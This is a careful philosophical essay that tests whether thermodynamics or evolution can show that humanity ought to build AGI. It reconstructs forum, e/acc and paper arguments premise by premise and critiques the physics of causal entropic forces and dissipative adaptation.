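# Whether physics or evolution can give humanity a purpose

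## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Some writers hold that humanity exists to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. They base the claim on science rather than religion, specifically on thermodynamics (the physics of heat, work and energy) and the theory of evolution. A forum user, thoughtfuhk (2018), gave an early and very short version of the argument in *Life's purpose is to create artificial general intelligence*, reasoning that life's purpose is to optimise, that AGI will probably be a better optimiser than humans are, and that the purpose of the human species is therefore to work on AGI. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began in 2022 and argues for faster technological growth, draws partly on the same physics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) describes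 the movement's aim as following the "will of the universe".

Suppose a young engineer reads the claim that humanity's purpose is to make AGI, and wonders whether to take a job at a company that builds AI. For the claim to bear on her choice, the physics and biology behind it would have to be right. They would also have to show more than that humans are likely to bring AGI about, since people produce many things, such as landfill, that nobody considers a calling. Even if the science showed that humanity is *for* making AGI, she would still need a reason to care.

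Others have started from similar premises and reached different conclusions. VoidDetector (2018), in *Scientific/objective purpose of human species, may be to replicate universes*, also appeals to the laws of thermodynamics and proposes the purpose stated in its title. *The successor of entropy reduction from consciousness* starts from a trend towards *less* entropy, at least locally, and concludes that AGI is the next necessary carrier of that trend. Since similar premises lead to different purposes, and opposite entropy trends both lead to AGI, the terms used in these arguments are a good place to look for problems.

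### Three senses of "purpose"

The word "purpose" covers at least three things, which we can distinguish using the example of a human heart. The heart pumps blood, it makes a sound, and its owner values it.

An *effect* is anything a thing brings about, whether or not the thing is there to do so. The heart's effects include pumping blood, making a thumping sound, slightly warming the chest and using up oxygen. The list could go on indefinitely, and being on it does not make an effect special.

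A *function* is the effect people have in mind when they say what a thing is for. The heart's function is to pump, not to thump, even though the thump is useful to doctors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) similarly observes that noses hold up glasses but are not there to do so, and notes that accounts of function typically try to exclude such accidental usefulness. They also typically try to allow for malfunction, so that a heart that pumps feebly is failing at its function but one that beats very quietly is not. Philosophers disagree about what makes an effect a function. Some look to a trait's history and others to its present role.

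*Purpose*, in the sense that matters to the engineer, is an end that someone has reason to pursue. The heart's owner wants to go on living and has things to live for, so the fact that a certain pill will keep her heart going favours taking the pill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls such a fact a normative reason, or, in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. A normative reason differs from a motive. In the entry's example, a finance minister may bring in a sugar tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. This motive explains her action but does not count in favour of the tax, though the tax's effect on child obesity might.

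Other reasons can also outweigh a normative reason. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to. What the speaker ought to do depends on which reason is stronger. So even if making AGI were an end the engineer had reason to pursue, it would not follow that she ought to pursue it. She would first have to weigh that reason against any reasons not to, such as the dangers of the technology.

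Knowing what a thing does, or even what it is for, does not settle what anyone should do about it. The function of a transplant patient's diseased heart is still to pump blood, but she has good reason to let a surgeon remove it. Conversely, a parent listening to a baby's chest has reason to care about the sound of the heartbeat, even though making that sound is not a function of the heart.

The forum thread *The purpose of human life is probably to create "Artificial General Intelligence"* (2018) clearly shows a shift from one sense to another. One participant objected that the laws of thermodynamics describe tendencies, and that nobody can infer a purpose from a tendency. The original poster replied that nature does seem to have a goal of maximising entropy, because scientific papers commonly call entropy maximisation a goal or objective. Papers may use those words, but in mathematics an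 "objective" is just the quantity that a calculation maximises or minimises. A soap bubble settles into the shape with the least surface area for its volume, and a physicist can call least surface area the bubble's objective without supposing that anyone has a reason to want it.

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark counts a thing as having purpose if it serves goals, whether its own or another entity's. This definition works for describing machines, but it is too weak for the question here. A conscript serves a general's goals but may have no reason to. The word "purpose" is best kept for ends that someone has reason to pursue, with "effect" and "function" for the rest.

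### Entropy, free energy and local order

*Entropy* is a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's observable state. Ten coins on a tray make a fair model. Let the observable state be the number of heads. Only one arrangement gives ten heads, whereas 252 of the 1,024 possible arrangements give five. Someone who starts with ten heads and keeps shaking the tray will soon see a number near the middle, and the only reason is that most of the arrangements are there. Physicists write the entropy of a state as

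S = k ln W

where W is the number of arrangements (for a system in which all of them are equally likely), ln is the natural logarithm and k is a fixed constant. The logarithm is there so that the entropies of two separate systems add up when their arrangements multiply.

The *second law of thermodynamics* is that the total entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything outside it, does not decrease. LibreTexts' *Life Emerging Structures and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* states that the total disorder of all the participants in a physical process "never" decreases. The quotation marks around "never" are in the original, and they fit because a decrease is possible but improbable. Ten shaken coins all land heads about once in a thousand tries. For the molecules in a glass of water, the equivalent event is so improbable that no one should expect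 to see it.

"Disorder" is a risky shorthand for entropy. ComPADRE's *Biological consequences of the 2nd law of thermodynamics* calls it misleading, because the law is a quantitative statement about entropy, and an arrangement that looks tidy may have the higher total entropy. The page gives the example of oil and water, which separate by themselves into two neat layers. The second law favours this separation once one counts how both energy and entropy spread out. A similar process forms the membranes of living cells.

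Suppose 1,000 joules (J) of heat flow from a large block at 400 kelvin (K) to another at 300 K. Because the blocks are large, their temperatures barely change, and the change in each block's entropy is the heat it gains or loses divided by its temperature. The hot block loses 1,000/400 = 2.5 J/K, and the cold block gains 1,000/300, or about 3.33 J/K. Total entropy rises by about 0.83 J/K, which is why heat flows in this direction and does not flow back unaided. The rate at which a process creates entropy is its *entropy production*.

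When heat leaks from the hotter block to the colder one, the blocks lose *free energy*, the part of a system's energy that can still do work, such as lifting a weight or driving a chemical reaction. An ideal engine between the two blocks could have used up to a quarter of those 1,000 J to lift a weight. Once the heat has leaked across, that 250 J of work can no longer be done, although every joule of energy still exists. The lost work equals the entropy created (0.83 J/K) times the colder temperature (300 K). Living things also lose free energy continually. OpenStax's *The Laws of Thermodynamics* explains that no reaction in a cell is completely efficient, so every transfer of energy loses some usable energy and raises the entropy of the universe.

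The second law concerns total entropy, so one part of a system can lose entropy and become more orderly as long as another part gains at least as much. For example, when a gram of water in a puddle freezes at 0 °C, its molecules lock into a crystal and it gives off about 334 J of heat. The water's entropy falls by roughly 1.22 J/K. If the air is at −18 °C, its entropy rises by roughly 1.31 J/K, so the total increases. Macmillan's *Energy transformation and the second law of thermodynamics* makes the same point about a cell, whose interior can lose entropy because the heat it releases increases disorder in its environment.

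In response to creationists who think entropy prevents evolution, the magazine Astronomy (2017) argues that the most likely path to higher total entropy often includes a local decrease. Its example is an interstellar cloud, where gravity supplies the energy for the local decrease. This is enough to refute the idea that life breaks the second law, but it does not show that the law requires life, let alone minds or machines. That conclusion would require further physics.

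### Natural selection

*Natural selection* needs three conditions: individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Suppose one animal in a hundred has a heart that pumps slightly better, its young always inherit the trait, and animals with the trait leave 10% more surviving young than the rest. After fifty generations, just over half the population has the better heart. Existing variants spread or decline according to how well they reproduce in the conditions of the time, without any plan or foresight.

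The theory of natural selection matters for talk of purpose because it explains why living things look designed. Before Charles Darwin, the best available explanation was that a benevolent creator had made them for certain ends. We still explain manufactured things in this way. Windscreen wipers can clear water, and that is why a manufacturer put them there. *Function and Teleology* sets out how pumping can similarly explain why hearts exist, with selection in the manufacturer's place. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) considers the same argument. Ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped the ancestors survive and reproduce, so pumping is part of the reason a person has a heart today. The thumping contributed nothing. The article then raises the difficulty that a person's heart is supposed to pump that person's blood, not an ancestor's. Whatever one makes of this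 difficulty, the history explains what caused hearts to exist, but does not by itself give people a reason to look after their own.

### Descriptive and normative statements

A *descriptive* statement is about how things are, were or will be, such as "This patient's heart pumps three litres a minute." A *normative* statement is about what someone ought to do, or has reason to do, such as "The surgeon ought to operate." The second statement follows from the first and a few other medical facts only if we add premises such as that the patient has reason to go on living and that the operation is worth its risks. People rarely state such ordinary premises, so the second statement can seem to follow from the medical facts alone.

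The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without acknowledging the change. He wrote that an "ought" expresses a new relation, so writers should explain how it follows from their statements about what is.

A *bridge premise* is a premise added to cross the *is-ought gap* between claims about what is and claims about what ought to be. An example is "People ought to do what keeps them alive." "A heart ought to pump" is harder to classify. It looks normative because it sets a standard for hearts, but it is not obvious that it gives anyone a reason to do anything. An argument from humanity's function to humanity's duty may rely on that ambiguity.

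### The checks, in order

Judging the argument from nature to AGI takes nine steps:

1. Write it out premise by premise, so that no step stays hidden in the wording.
2. Check the physics, and in particular whether physical processes favour states that produce more entropy.
3. Calculate what entropy would recommend if someone did adopt it as a standard for action.
4. Check the biology: whether evolution serves such a trend by producing intelligence.
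5. Decide whether making AGI would be a function of humanity or only one of its effects.
6. Test whether any ought follows from the facts alone.
7. Test the bridge premise that whatever nature tends towards is good.
8. Test the bridge premise that a thing ought to perform its function.
9. Put rival accounts of human value and purpose through the same tests.

An argument can fail one of these checks and pass the others. It is true that hearts thump, but thumping is not what hearts are for. Similarly, someone could get the thermodynamics right without showing that anyone ought to do anything, or could attach a defensible view about functions and duties to bad biology. If a conclusion depends on a premise that fails, the argument doesn't establish it, however strong the other premises are. The conclusion might still be true on other grounds. For example, the 2018 post by thoughtfuhk also lists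 some possible benefits of AGI, and if those benefits are real, they count in favour of building it whether or not the argument from entropy works.

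## Writing the argument out premise by premise

Writers who derive a human purpose from physics rarely number their steps. In their forum posts, newsletters and essays, a single sentence can contain a claim about heat, a claim about evolution and a recommendation. To check such an argument, it helps to identify the conclusion first, then collect the sentences that support it and set aside anything that could be false without affecting the conclusion. If someone could accept everything that remains and still reject the conclusion without contradicting herself, a premise is missing. The fair way to fill the gap is to add the most plausible premise that makes the conclusion follow, and to note that the writer never stated it.

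Three texts, written between 2018 and 2026, draw on roughly the same stock of premises:

- P1: Physical processes favour states that produce more entropy.
- P2: Evolution serves this tendency by producing intelligence.
- P3: Humanity can make AGI, which would serve it better.
- P4: So making AGI is humanity's function.
- P5a: What nature tends towards is good.
- P5b: A thing ought to perform its function.
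- C: Humanity ought to make AGI.

P5a and P5b are alternative bridge premises. Someone who accepts P5a can get from P3 to C without saying what humanity is for. She can argue that nature tends towards more entropy production, that this is good, and that AGI would bring more of it. Strictly, she also needs the modest premise that people ought to bring about what is good when nothing outweighs it. Someone who relies on P5b has to say what humanity is for, so she needs P4, which does not follow from P1 to P3 as they stand. The step marked by "so" depends on an unstated assumption about what turns an effect into a function, and a critic could reject that assumption while accepting all the physics and biology.

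### A forum argument from entropy to AGI

On 6 January 2018 a user called ProgrammingGodJordan opened a thread on The Philosophy Forum with the short argument from optimisation. Two days later, after several objections, the user posted a six-step version, numbered 1.a to 1.f, that kept the conclusion but started from entropy.

Step 1.a is that evolution "is optimising ways of contributing to the increase of entropy" while systems slowly approach equilibrium. This combines P1 with the beginning of P2. Steps 1.b and 1.c complete P2 by adding that intelligent behaviour is one way of contributing to the increase, and that nature was finding better ways as species became more intelligent. The remaining steps support P3. Even if people improve their brains with gene editing or implants, the number of neurons that fit inside a skull will limit them (1.d). The laws of physics allow intelligence in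 other materials without this limit (1.e), so AGI is the next step in finding better ways to increase entropy (1.f). ProgrammingGodJordan concludes that "the purpose of the human species" is to create AGI.

Writing the argument out this way exposes some gaps that are easy to miss in the original. P1 is that physical processes *favour* the states that produce more entropy, which is a stronger claim than that entropy increases. A river flows downhill, but it does not follow that rivers favour the steepest route. Another gap is that steps 1.d to 1.f, which are about AGI being more intelligent than people, bear on entropy only if the trend in 1.c continues beyond biology. thoughtfuhk, in *Life's purpose is to create Artificial General Intelligence [WRONG]*, made nearly the same argument on a second forum and supported it with a physics paper on causal entropic forces, which relates intelligent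 behaviour to keeping many futures open.

The conclusion is also ambiguous. If "purpose" means function, ProgrammingGodJordan has argued only for P4. The argument needs P5b to reach C, and none of its steps contains P5b. But the 6 January version ends by saying our purpose is "to focus on AGI development", which sounds like advice.

Another version of the argument uses *teleonomy*, biologists' term for the apparent goal-directedness that living things get from natural processes rather than from a designer, as a scientific rather than religious sense of purpose. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid theology, but teleonomy supplies at most a function, so it could help with P4 but would leave P5b still unsupported.

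The strongest form of the argument is as follows. Physical processes favour states that produce more entropy. Where selection has produced more intelligent species, those species have increased entropy production, and humanity has increased it the most. Brains have limits, and only humanity can make something without those limits, namely AGI. Humanity therefore contributes to the process by handing it on to AGI, and a thing's function is its contribution to a larger process. Since a thing ought to perform its function, humanity ought to make AGI.

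### Where the forum objections land

Participants objected to this argument at several different points, and the labels help to sort out what each objection would show if it succeeded.

Several objections concern P2. In ProgrammingGodJordan's thread, a participant named tom asked how evolution could select for increasing entropy, since replication and variation seemed absent from the source cited for the first step. Another, Marchesk, pointed out that only some species have become more intelligent. Bacteria, plants, fungi and insects vastly outnumber mammals and birds, and horseshoe crabs have kept a similar form for more than 400 million years. A third participant replied that Darwinian evolution has no direction, because environments change and a trait that helps now may later do harm. When someone revived the thread in 2022, another participant added that more than 99% of species have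 died out, so any overall direction would be towards extinction.

A defender can accept much of this by weakening P2 to the claim that intelligence has sometimes evolved, and that entropy production rose when it did. This version does not require evolution to be directed at intelligence, or most lineages to acquire it, but it gives P4 less support. If intelligence is one outcome among many, it is harder to see why humanity's function should be to extend that outcome in particular.

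The participant fishfry challenged P4 by asking how anyone knows that the purpose of life isn't to create cars or flat-screen televisions. The original poster did not see the relevance, but the question is relevant because people also make televisions, which turn usable energy into heat. A better reply would have been that P3 is comparative, meaning that AGI would serve the tendency *better* than a television does. However, that reply commits the defender to comparing AGI with everything else humanity could make.

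On the second forum, thoughtfuhk's thread went on for pages before anyone got an example of a task by which intelligence increases entropy. The example was reading. A participant called Strange then asked how reading increases entropy, and whether fast reading increases it more than slow reading. The reply was that reading helps people reach more of the activities associated with maximising entropy. This didn't answer Strange's question, because it was about how many things a reader can go on to do rather than how reading affects entropy.

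Strange also made a more general version of fishfry's objection to P4, arguing that even if increasing entropy is "a thing that intelligent agents do", that alone does not make it the purpose of intelligence. In reply, thoughtfuhk appealed to the trend again, saying that nature does not stop at one species, so humanity's goal is to trigger the next step. This could not answer Strange, who was asking what makes any trend a purpose. Someone else told thoughtfuhk that nature has no intentions, and a moderator closed the thread for lack of evidence.

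Marchesk also said that they did not have the goal of creating AI and would choose humanity over AI. This remark does not dispute P1 to P4, and it is not yet an argument against C, since people can lack goals that they have reason to adopt. But it exposes the missing premise, because Marchesk could concede that humanity has the function of making AGI and still ask why anyone should perform it.

### The e/acc chain from physics to "the will of the universe"

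The chain in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is longer. It begins with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter driven by an outside energy source can settle into forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well. Jezos and bayeslord take this to mean a strong form of P1, that futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy are exponentially more probable. They explain replication the same way, since more organisms use up free energy faster, and they treat evolution as a special case of the principle. They then reach P2 by describing intelligence as a version of the principle that works on shorter timescales, by letting an organism notice patterns in its surroundings that lead to resources.

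Jezos and bayeslord next extend the idea from organisms to groups. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs energy towards maintaining and growing civilisation. For P3, they expect higher forms of intelligence to win out because they are better at finding resources, and they argue that intelligence will have to move to non-biological materials to spread to the stars. They think working directly on the technology for this move is one of the best ways to speed up the growth of intelligence.

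A good part of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is an argument against central control, which we can set aside here. Jezos and bayeslord base it partly on Fisher's theorem in genetics, by which a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. They infer that societies should keep a lot of variety and let markets select from it. Whether or not that inference holds, someone could accept C and want a government to build AGI, or reject C and still prefer markets.

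The recommendation is hard to find. Many of the relevant sentences report what e/acc "aims" to do or has "faith" in, and a movement can report its aims accurately without giving outsiders a reason to share them. Jezos and bayeslord do write that "we should seek" independence from any one substrate and new resources beyond the solar system, but they introduce this as a way to maintain life and intelligence. The advice may be sound and still give no reason to act to someone who doesn't share that goal, just as telling someone to leave now to catch the 8:15 train gives her no reason to leave if she isn't traveling.

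The phrase "will of the universe" comes closest to a recommendation without an "in order to". Jezos and bayeslord explain it as leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards greater and smarter civilisations. A bias in probabilities is not literally a will. If the phrase is a figure of speech, it is only a claim about which futures are likely, and to reach C we must add that the likely direction is good. So the argument needs P5a, which the text implies but never states as a premise. It doesn't need P5b, because it contains no claim about humanity's function.

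*Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), an essay in the newsletter Turing Church, states the bridge premise more plainly, agreeing that "we should align with the will of the universe". Its author is less sure of the physics, and expects that explaining how life and consciousness emerge will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. So a supporter can be more confident of the bridge premise than of the thermodynamics it is supposed to connect to an ought.

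A critic, Émile Torres, reaches C explicitly in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. On Torres's reconstruction, e/acc measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use all the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. On this view, the more energy a civilisation uses, the better it fits what the universe "wants", and since AGI is probably the best way to climb the scale, people have an obligation to speed up research on it. Torres then dismisses the argument as a fallacy that treats what is as what ought to be. That objection is fair if the argument has no bridge premise. With P5a included, the argument no longer infers an *ought* from an *is* alone, so a critic has to say what is wrong with P5a.

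Early in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord also write that the universe favours matter that converts free energy into *entropy*. Later, when they describe the will of the universe, they write that it favours civilisations that convert free energy into *utility*, which suggests something useful or valuable. Entropy and utility are different, since a bonfire and a hospital can use the same amount of fuel without being equally useful. The argument is much more attractive if the universe favours utility, but the physics they cite concerns entropy.

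*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* professes no special loyalty to living tissue as the material that minds are made of. The argument needs something like this premise, because otherwise a reader could accept that nature favours spreading life but deny that machines would count as more of it. This indifference to biology does not amount to AI successionism, the view that AI should succeed humanity even at the cost of human extinction, since someone who does not care what minds are made of could still want the existing ones to survive.

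Put as charitably as possible, the e/acc argument is this:

1. Matter that captures and uses more free energy is more likely to persist and spread (P1).
2. Life, intelligence and civilisation are successively better ways of doing so (P2).
3. AGI, which biology does not limit, would do so better still, and people can make it (P3).
4. The direction of this process, towards more widespread and more capable intelligence, is good (P5a, added).
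5. So people ought to help it along by making AGI (C).

The fourth line is more appealing than the bare claim that entropy production is good, but some of its appeal may come from the word "intelligence". A reader who already values intelligence has a reason to want more of it, whether or not nature tends toward it.

### A paper that answers "no" from first principles

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) begins with the heat problem that AI growth might cause. Every joule that a data centre consumes ends up as heat, and the Earth gets rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Zhu and Zhu regard solar and wind power as safe because they only redirect energy already arriving from the Sun, whereas fossil and nuclear fuels release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. If computing keeps growing exponentially, they argue, heat will become its main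 limit within decades, and ecosystems may fail abruptly once that limit is passed.

Zhu and Zhu then ask whether people should halt this growth, and write that the answer, "objectively analyzed from first principles", is "an unequivocal no". The question is about what people should do, so the first principles cannot all come from physics.

They give two reasons. The first is that the growth of complex systems is among the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe". They argue that open systems evolve to maximise the flow and dissipation of energy, that life is an engine for this, and that intelligence is the latest and most capable medium for it. Halting its development would therefore contradict "the nature of life". The first part of this argument is P1 and P2. The words "imperatives" and "nature" supply the bridge from these claims to what people ought to do. But a physical imperative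 is presumably something nobody can disobey, so there would be no need to tell people to obey it. If people *can* halt the growth of AI, then doing so contradicts no law of physics, and "the nature of life" has to be a standard that people ought to respect. That is a version of P5a, which Zhu and Zhu do not defend separately.

The other reason is survival. Zhu and Zhu argue that systems which stop adapting eventually fail, and that advanced AI could remove more waste heat from the rest of society than it adds. They calculate total heat as the existing baseline, minus what AI saves elsewhere, plus what AI itself gives off. They suggest, only as a supposition, that one joule of computing might eliminate ten joules of inefficiency. At that rate, if society's baseline were 100 units, AI that gave off 3 would save 30, and the total would fall to 73. In their example of ship routing, they say that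 tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing could save tens of thousands of tons of fuel. Since a ton of heavy fuel oil holds roughly 11,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be around ten thousand to one, but they give no source for the figures, and a favourable case like this is weak evidence about the economy as a whole.

What they recommend doing with the saving shows which reason carries more weight. They compare four paths:

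- Without AI, heat output grows with the economy until the planet can no longer shed it.
- On the "accelerationist" path, people put the whole saving back into AI, use up the remaining headroom too, and run just below the planet's limit.
- On the "centrist" path, they reinvest the saving until heat output is back near the old baseline.
- On the "environmentalist" path, they keep much of the saving, and heat output stays below the baseline.

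If paths were judged by how well they serve the tendency to dissipate energy, the accelerationist path should beat the centrist one for as long as it lasted. Zhu and Zhu reject it because a civilisation running at its thermal limit would have no slack to absorb a shock such as a large solar flare. They also reject strict environmentalism, because a civilisation that stays small could not cope with pandemics or cosmic impacts. They settle on a band around the centrist path, with total heat kept at or below the baseline. For the sake of survival, they therefore limit the dissipation that open systems supposedly evolve to maximise.

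So the paper has a second bridge premise, distinct from P5a and P5b, that civilisation ought to survive. Most readers will accept this without an argument from thermodynamics. It allows the strongest form of the paper's argument, in which people have reason to preserve civilisation, a civilisation without more advanced AI will eventually face dangers it cannot handle, AI can be scaled within a safe heat budget, and so people ought not to halt it. Physics helps to describe the dangers and the means of avoiding them, but does not supply the goal. The argument then depends on whether survival requires such AI and whether AI would itself add to the dangers.

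Even if all of that holds, the argument shows only that humanity ought not to halt the growth of AI, which is weaker than C. This does not by itself mean that anyone in particular ought to work on AI, or that its growth has to reach AGI. Zhu and Zhu come closer to C when they call accelerating intelligence the most potent defence against the heat limit, but this again depends on the claims about survival.

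The texts therefore differ most in the second half of the argument:

| | ProgrammingGodJordan | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | Zhu and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4 (function) | Stated, as "purpose" | Absent | Absent |
| P5a (nature's direction is good) | Not stated; would offer another route to C | Needed; implied by "will of the universe" | Needed for the argument from "the nature of life"; implied |
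| P5b (a thing ought to perform its function) | Needed to get from P4 to C; not stated | Not needed | Not needed |
| Other bridge | None | Maintaining life and intelligence | Survival of civilisation |
| Conclusion | P4, or C if "purpose" is advice | C, expressed as a movement's aim | AI growth ought not to stop |

### "It will come", "it is our role" and "we ought to make it"

Much of the persuasive force of these texts comes from treating three conclusions as one: that AGI will come, that making it is our role, and that we ought to make it. Each can be true without the others. An epidemiologist may be sure that another influenza pandemic will come without thinking it is anyone's role to start one. A sperm cell's function is to fertilise an egg, but almost none do, so a thing can have a role it will probably never fulfil. And if AGI would cure many diseases safely, people might have good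 reason to make it even if making it was not their role and they would probably fail.

P1 to P3 also don't establish that AGI *will* come, because P3 is only the claim that humanity can make it. To predict that it will come, a defender has to add that the tendency is strong enough to overcome war, regulation, lack of money and a change of mind. Some e/acc writers claim this. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes the claim in the movement's manifesto that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped".

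This kind of confidence fits badly with a call to action. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on England's physics, compares nature's supposed preference with gravity. Someone thrown out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity, so if people can choose whether to follow nature's preference, that preference can't be very strong. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example hears that AGI is certain to arrive whatever anyone does. If that is true, her taking the job makes no difference to whether it arrives, and if her work could make a difference, its arrival was not certain.

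The defender's best reply is that the tendency is a matter of probability and speed. AGI may be likely in the long run, and people may still be able to hasten or delay it by decades. This is coherent, and *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* requires this reading, since there would be no point in urging people to accelerate a process whose pace they could not affect. But if the engineer can push either way, she cannot conclude which way to push just because the odds favour one direction. She still needs P5a, or some other reason to prefer that direction.

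She might have a reason to take the job that doesn't depend on entropy. If somebody is going to build AGI anyway, it could be better for careful people to do it. That may well be a good reason, depending on how careful the company is and whether her presence would change anything.

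## Checking the thermodynamic premises

P1, the claim that physical processes favour states that produce more entropy, goes well beyond the second law. Coffee in an open mug produces entropy much faster than coffee in a vacuum flask, but both are consistent with the law, and nothing in it favours the mug. P1 therefore needs other support. On the forums, thoughtfuhk took that support mostly from a physics paper on causal entropic forces, while Jezos and bayeslord took it from England's work on dissipative adaptation.

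### Causal entropic forces

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, and random jostling keeps moving them towards the crumpled ones. Physicists call this pull an entropic force and write it as

F = T ∇S

where T is the temperature and ∇S, the gradient of the entropy, gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

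Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, kept the form of this equation but changed what the entropy counts. Instead of the arrangements a system could have now, they considered the paths it could follow over a set time τ, starting from its present state X. The *path entropy* is

S_c(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X) d(path)

where Pr(path | X) is the probability of a path given that starting state, and the integral runs over all the paths. If there are M paths and all are equally likely, the formula reduces to k ln M, so path entropy is high when many different futures are open.

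A walker in a corridor of five squares must step to a neighbouring square each turn, choosing at random when there are two. From an end square, the walker has two possible two-step walks, so the path entropy is k ln 2, or about 0.69k. The future is more open from the middle square, where there are four equally likely walks and the path entropy is k ln 4, or about 1.39k.

The *causal entropic force* is

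F = T_c ∇S_c

and it pushes a system towards states with more open futures. T_c sets the strength of the push. Wissner-Gross and Freer call it a temperature, but it is a free setting, separate from the temperature of the system's surroundings. The force vanishes if τ is zero, if nothing in the system or its surroundings is random, or if the system behaves in the same way wherever it is.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. In the simplest, the force pushed a particle in a two-dimensional box to the centre, which is farthest from the walls. In the second, a pole hung from a cart and the force acted only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced there. They suggest this is because a pole can get to any other angle most easily from the top. It happened when the force was strong enough to supply the energy for lifting the pole and τ was longer than the pole would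 take to fall through a half-circle.

The other two simulations imitate tests of animal intelligence. In the tool puzzle, a large disc represented the animal, and a small disc sat in a tube too narrow for the large disc. Under the causal entropic force, the large disc knocked another small disc into the tube, which freed the one inside. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each had a handle on the same string, and pulling both handles at once was by far the most effective way to bring a third disc within reach. Each disc followed its own causal entropic force, and the two lined up and pushed the handles down together.

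In every case, Wissner-Gross and Freer put the force into the model. They describe "selectively applying causal entropic forcing" to parts of each system, such as the cart but not the pole. Outside a simulation, a pole on a free cart swings for a while, loses energy to friction and ends up hanging down. Hewitt (2013), in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, accurately attributes the balanced pole to "a modified version of thermodynamics". In the thread where thoughtfuhk relied on the paper, Bender made the same point by remarking that they had never seen a pendulum swing itself upside down.

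The force could still exist as a strategy that some agents follow. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent might learn a model of its world, sample possible futures from the model and act to keep as many open as it can. They mention programs that play the board game Go by maximising the number of positions they can still reach. This strategy may well help agents to survive, but it would not support P1, because it need not produce much heat. Producing entropy can even close options off. For example, setting fire to a car's full tank produces a great deal of entropy and rules out nearly all the journeys the car could have made.

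*Causal Entropic Forces* itself makes it easy to confuse entropy production with path diversity. Its opening paragraphs present the idea as extending a supposed bias towards maximum entropy *production* from the present moment to a longer period, but the quantity it then defines is the diversity of paths. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* reported the result as a "Maximum Causal Entropy Production Principle". Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) more carefully introduced path entropy as a related quantity with its own definition.

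### Kappen's objection

Even as a model, the theory has a problem. Kappen (2018), in *Comment*, argued that the force in it is zero in the very examples that Wissner-Gross and Freer report. Kappen considers systems that move in short steps, so that

next state = present state + f(present state) + noise

where f covers all the predictable influences, such as gravity or momentum. The argument then goes as follows.

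1. Each step depends only on the present state. The entropy of a whole path is therefore the sum of the entropies of its steps, each averaged over the states the system might be in by then.
2. The noise follows a bell curve, and the entropy of a bell curve depends on its width but not on where its centre is. In one dimension, with k set to 1 and a variance of ν, it is ½ ln(2πν) + ½.
3. The function f moves the centre of the curve and leaves the width alone. If the noise has the same width in every state, each step contributes the same entropy wherever the system happens to be.
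4. The path entropy is therefore the same from every starting point. Its gradient is zero, and so is the force.

The corridor shows why this is surprising but correct. In the first version, the walker had one option at the ends and two elsewhere, so the randomness depended on position. If the walker instead tosses a coin on every square, and stays put whenever the coin calls for a step through the wall, there are four equally likely two-step walks from every square. The path entropy is then k ln 4 everywhere, so nothing pushes the walker away from the walls.

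Kappen allows that the force can be real if the noise varies from place to place, or if the walls absorb whatever hits them. Absorbing walls remove some of the paths that start near them, but the interesting behaviour would then come entirely from the walls. The main text of *Causal Entropic Forces* gives zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region. But Kappen points out that Wissner-Gross and Freer specify elastic collisions in all their examples, so a particle bounces off the wall and its path continues.

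Another exception is a system with hidden variables. How the visible part of such a system changes can depend on its past as well as its present, so the first step of the argument fails. Kappen thinks this might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, though not the particle or the pole, and notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer never mention needing hidden variables.

The last exception concerns continuous time. As the time step shrinks towards zero, the path entropy falls towards minus infinity and stops being well defined. One can replace it with a relative entropy, which compares the system's paths with those of a reference system and does vary with the starting point. But then the force depends on the choice of reference system, and *Causal Entropic Forces* does not specify one.

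The simulated pole did balance, but the published theory does not explain why. A different formula for keeping options open might do better, and might even describe how clever animals behave. But thoughtfuhk treats the paper as having shown that intelligent things maximise entropy. The paper did not show this for thermodynamic entropy, and left it in doubt for the kind of entropy it defines itself.

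### Brain signals and the third meaning of "entropy"

thoughtfuhk also cited a brain study as evidence that greater consciousness brings greater entropy. Guevara Erra, Mateos and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a statistical mechanics of consciousness*, analysed electrical and magnetic recordings from nine people, seven of them with epilepsy, who were awake, asleep or having seizures. They measured how closely each pair of signals kept in step, and counted a pair as connected if the match was above a threshold. Then they calculated how many ways there were to choose that number of connected pairs from all the possible pairs:

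S = ln C, where C = N! / (p! (N − p)!)

Here N is the number of possible pairs and p is the number of connected ones. One set of 144 magnetic sensors gave 10,296 possible pairs. Four sensors would give six. If three of the six pairs are connected, there are 20 ways to choose them, but if all six are connected there is only one way, so the entropy is ln 1, which is zero. This entropy is therefore highest when half the pairs are connected.

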